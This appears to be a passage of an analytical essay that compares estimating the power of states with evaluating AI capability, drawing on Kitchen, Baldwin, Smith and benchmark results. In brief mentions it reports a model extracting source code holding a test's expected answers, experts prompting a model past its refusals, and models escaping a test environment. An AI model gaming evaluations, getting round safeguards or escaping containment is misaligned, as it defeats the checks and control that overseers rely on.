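Kitchen recommends assessing each domain separately instead of producing one national total. By "domain" he means the issue at stake, or the part of another state's behaviour that somebody wants to change, which Baldwin calls scope. The analyst begins with a theory of how a resource would produce an effect, under what conditions and at what cost, and then works out what counts as an advantage in that domain. In some domains ranking first is enough, while in others the size of the gap matters. The United States has more military aircraft than the next five countries combined, but its financial power comes from the central position of the dollar and American-regulated banks in the world's payments. The analyst chooses a statistic and checks whether good data exist only after these steps.

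Adding up the parts works best in economic, financial and technological domains, where they have prices. In the military domain, Kitchen doubts that anyone can combine ships, aircraft, satellites and cyber units into one figure without making some assumption about the fighting to come. Composite measures can help scholars who study the causes of major wars over long periods, but he thinks governments shouldn't use them to plan policy.

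Some governments instead use net assessment to compare the strengths and weaknesses of competing sides and judge how the competition between them may develop. According to Kitchen, its practitioners have distrusted approaches driven mainly by data and avoided a combined score, preferring many separate studies of different parts of the competition. These studies are harder to summarise for a minister than a league table, but a reader can see which conclusion depends on which assumption.

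Kitchen also recommends simulation, which includes war games and red-teaming (having people play the adversary). The players face a specified dispute and decide which capabilities to use, when to use them, and how much to sacrifice for success. Running several rounds shows how committed each side is. A stronger state may win the first round and lose interest, while a weaker state that cares more about the issue keeps returning to it.

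Abbot Smith had less faith in such exercises. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a Cold War paper that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) released in 1994, he complains that elaborate war games have too often given the wrong answer about how a war would end. He thought the judgement of experienced officers would be about as useful in four cases out of five. Kitchen, however, wants policymakers to discover how an opponent might respond, and they can learn that from a game even if a real dispute would end differently.

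### Where states and models are alike

There seems to be no established literature comparing estimates of state power with estimates of AI capability. Anyone making the comparison has to argue by analogy between two separate fields, and specialists in either might dispute the result.

People mistake resources for results in both fields. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models competition between states, assumes that a nation's power in AI depends on its total computing capacity. The paper also notes that a country needs skilled workers to develop that capacity, and the assumption may be a reasonable simplification. But two countries with equal computing capacity could train quite different systems, and one of them might have few organisations able to use what it trained. People make the same mistake about a single AI model when they infer from its size or training cost that it can do a certain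 job.

Spending on AI use can mislead in the same way. Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens per solved programming task in one harness as in another, although its scores were almost the same. An executive who measured a company's progress in AI by its token bill would repeat the error that Kitchen finds in measuring a state's power by its military budget.

Composite scores hide a choice of purpose in both fields. A CINC score reflects a decision to give steel a weight of one sixth, and an AI index reflects a decision about which benchmarks to collect. But Epoch AI uses data to estimate how strongly each benchmark's scores respond to capability, and its index predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, whereas the general-purpose ratio did no better than guessing for conflicts between states. Composite scores may therefore deserve more trust for models than for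 states, at least for tasks like those in the index.

Stability is weaker evidence for an index than successful prediction. Correlates of War reports that its new CINC scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones after a thorough revision of the underlying data. This is reassuring about the data, but two versions of an index with the same unsuitable weights would also agree. A stronger check for an AI index is whether it predicts results on work that its makers didn't include.

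Rankings also become targets. In the Vietnam War, Robert McNamara's Department of Defense used counts of enemy dead as a main measure of performance, which Kitchen says had perverse effects. Kitchen compares such measures to a fitness tracker whose owner wants to get healthier but ends up chasing a step count. He worries that governments will judge a policy by whether it raises their rank in an index. Similarly, a developer that wants to top a leaderboard has an incentive to train for the benchmark's tasks, whether or not customers need them.

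The damage may be worse in AI. A government that builds steelworks to raise its CINC score at least ends up with steel, while a developer that trains a model on a benchmark's answers may gain nothing except the score. States can falsify their statistics, but in AI the system being tested can itself interfere with the measurement, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

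### Nobody can rerun a war

The main advantage of AI testing over assessing the power of states is that a tester can copy a model and run it again under the same conditions. If a system succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is about one in ten million, so ten failures would be strong evidence against the 80% estimate. A historian of Vietnam has only one war to study, and other wars add evidence only by analogy because they involved different armies, aims and terrain.

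Repetition also helps testers choose between the two explanations that Baldwin compared, poor use of good resources and resources that didn't suit the purpose. Historians can't rerun the Vietnam War with better generals to see which applies, but an AI tester can keep the task and the model fixed and change only the harness. Such a change accounts for the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, so the lower score partly reflects how the harness used the model. Baldwin's own explanation, unsuitable resources, fits better where models misread a screen, because good software skills don't make up for poor vision.

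Testers still need access to the same version of the model and the same environment, and a company may update either. Rerunning one task a thousand times provides no information about how the model would do on a different task. But these obstacles are much smaller than those a political scientist faces.

Political scientists also can't choose a random sample of disputes. Drezner (2019), in *Power*, notes that, in theory, states would be much less likely to fight if they agreed about their relative power, since the weaker side could concede beforehand. Wars would then tend to happen where power is hard to judge, and any index would have difficulty predicting their outcomes. This may partly explain why the capability ratio predicted so badly. Faults in a checkout don't drop out of the sample in this way before a repair is tested, so the evaluator can include easy and hard faults in whatever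 proportion suits the question.

Benchmarks and power indices also measure different things. CINC counts inputs such as steel and soldiers, while a benchmark counts the tasks a system completed. People are therefore less likely to commit the vehicle fallacy with benchmark scores than with power indices, but more likely to commit the exercise fallacy, because they may read a failure under one harness as a lack of ability.

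A benchmark is more like a military exercise than like CINC. In an exercise, troops perform a real task, such as crossing a river, but the organisers choose the task and decide what counts as success. Similarly, the AI-written repairs that passed the automatic tests but failed the maintainers' review met criteria that left out part of what the maintainers wanted.

### Does anybody push back?

Kitchen quotes the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the chance to have one's will prevail "also against resistance". On this view, an estimate of one party's power is incomplete without some account of the other, who may resist, bargain or not care. Many tasks for AI models, such as adding two six-digit numbers or repairing the shop's discount fault, involve no other party who could react to the model's attempts.

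One of the best reasons for specifying the circumstances of a state's power is that other parties react to it. A threat that worked last year may fail this year because its target has prepared for it. An evaluator running an addition test still needs to state the harness and budget, but doesn't have to forecast another party's reaction. Two such tests with the same settings should give similar results, apart from chance.

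Some AI tasks do have opponents. A system that attacks a computer network may face defenders, one that negotiates a price faces a seller, and one that tries to persuade people faces an audience with its own opinions. Smith's distinction between gross and net capabilities is useful for these tasks. A gross capability is what a state could do if nobody tried to stop it. One of his examples is that the Chinese Communists could send and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina. A net capability is what a state could do against opposition. His example that they could take the island of Quemoy "if opposed by Chinese Nationalist forces only" specifies the opponent, much as the Sprouts wanted.

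AISI's tests of Mythos Preview measured a gross capability, because nobody defended the simulated networks. A net estimate could be quite different. Suppose an AI system raises attackers' success rate from 10% to 30%, but defenders use the same system to close security holes and prevent two thirds of the successful attacks, which brings the rate back to 10%. The gross capability has tripled, but the risk to the networks is unchanged. If the defenders are slow to adopt the system, the risk rises during the delay.

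Smith thought policymakers needed net estimates, but intelligence officers had trouble making them because they weren't supposed to know their own side's war plans. An AI evaluator has a similar problem. The developer knows the model and its safeguards, but the bank or hospital under attack knows its own defences and may not want to share them.

Simulation is more realistic for some AI tasks than for wars. A test network can run the same software as a real one, so an exploit that works in the test is likely to work on a real computer with the same flaw. Human behavior is harder to reproduce. Defenders who know they are in an exercise may watch their screens more closely than usual, and one round won't show how an attacker and a defender adapt to each other.

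### How far do skills and resources transfer?

The general factor in benchmark scores suggests that AI skills go together more than Baldwin believed political resources do. A model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at programming too. Leaving out the task therefore tends to do less harm in comparing two models of very different strength than in comparing two states. But the gap between models' performance on software tasks and on visual computer use shows that AI skills are still far less fungible than money.

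Baldwin's warning that an asset can become a liability applies less often to models than to states. Skill at algebra, for example, rarely makes a model worse at writing letters. But a model's skill can become a liability because of how other people react to it, as happens with states. If a model is very good at hacking, its developer may add safeguards or restrict access, and an honest security tester may then get less help from it than from a weaker model.

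Drezner argues that the fungibility of a state's resources also depends on the time period an analyst has in mind. A government can't turn its wealth or reputation into soldiers quickly enough during a crisis, but over decades it can, and it may even change what other states want. Scholars who seem to disagree about power may therefore be thinking about different time periods.

Computing power is also fairly fungible over a few years, since a company can use the same chips to train a model for mathematics this year and for chemistry the next. But during a single attempt at a task, a model has to rely on the parameters it already has. The assumption in *AI Sovereignty* is therefore more plausible as a claim about what a country might achieve in ten years than about what its systems could do in a crisis next week. A statement of what a model "can" do should specify whether it refers to the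 model as it is or as it could be after a few more months of training.

### Where does the model end?

The Correlates of War project can work from an agreed list of states, each with a territory and a government. Researchers have no similar agreement on what counts as part of an AI model, and they disagree even about whether a developer's system prompt is part of what they are testing.

*Capabilities* (2024), a study of how to define the term for use in databases, holds that only material things can have capabilities. Code has no material parts, so on this view the computer running a piece of software has the capability, and the software itself does not. The study also allows several things to have a capability jointly. At the Rafah border crossing, for example, the fences, gates and armed guards together have the capability to let people through or stop them, though no single fence does.

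Applied to AI, this would mean that a file of parameters can't repair a checkout, but a running system with its tools may be able to. That fits what evaluators test. It leaves open how much of the surrounding software to count as part of the system, and most people will go on saying, loosely, that a model can write programs.

It can also be unclear what to count as part of a state's power. *AI Sovereignty* notes that a country may rely on foreign models and infrastructure and recruit skilled workers from abroad. An analyst has to decide whether those are part of the country's own capability, especially if a foreign government could cut them off. The same problem exists for AI to a greater degree, because an evaluator can change the tools "GPT-5" has from one test to the next, while allies and suppliers rarely change what people mean by "France".

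### Who chooses the aim?

A state usually decides for itself what to attempt, and analysts use its aims to narrow down which possible actions to consider. Smith points out that Britain could certainly conquer Iceland, and that doing so would affect American security. An intelligence report could still leave this out, because the conquest would serve no British purpose he knew of.

The user of an AI model normally chooses the aim, and a widely available model has many users. If one user in a million wanted to use it for a certain crime, a service with 100 million users would have about a hundred such people, so an aim that is very unlikely in any one user can still matter to the developer. The Sprouts' method of excluding remote contingencies therefore excludes fewer of them for AI, unless the evaluator can show that people with such an aim lack another necessary resource, such as a laboratory.

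Smith also argues that if a state's leaders truly couldn't bring themselves to order an act, the act is not a capability, even if the state is physically able to carry it out. He warns that analysts find this inability much harder to establish than a physical one. Few would have predicted, for example, that Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, could turn against Stalin. Refusals by AI models raise the same difficulty, because a model may reliably decline a request until somebody finds a prompt that gets it to comply, as AISI's experts did with GPT-5.5.

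Models sometimes pursue aims that nobody gave them, as when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026. Capability estimates for systems that work alone for long periods may therefore need a study of the systems' aims, similar to Smith's study of national objectives, as well as a list of what users want.

### How long does an estimate last?

Correlates of War publishes one CINC score per state per year. A yearly score is usually enough, because steelworks and cities take years to build, so the resources in the index change little from month to month. States can still surprise analysts within days by improvising or changing their minds, and Kitchen thinks such agility is itself a source of power.

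An AI system's performance can change within days even if its parameters don't. A developer can release a new harness, a host can turn off a tool, or a user can publish a better prompt. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. Last year's estimate of a state's steel production is probably still close, but last month's test of an AI system may have measured a combination of model and software that nobody uses any more.

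Evaluators can also update the estimate quickly. When a new harness comes out, they can rerun an automated test within days. Finding out what a change in the results means for users takes longer. The trial of programmers and the trial of laboratory novices each took months, and people may have moved on to other systems by the time such a trial ends.
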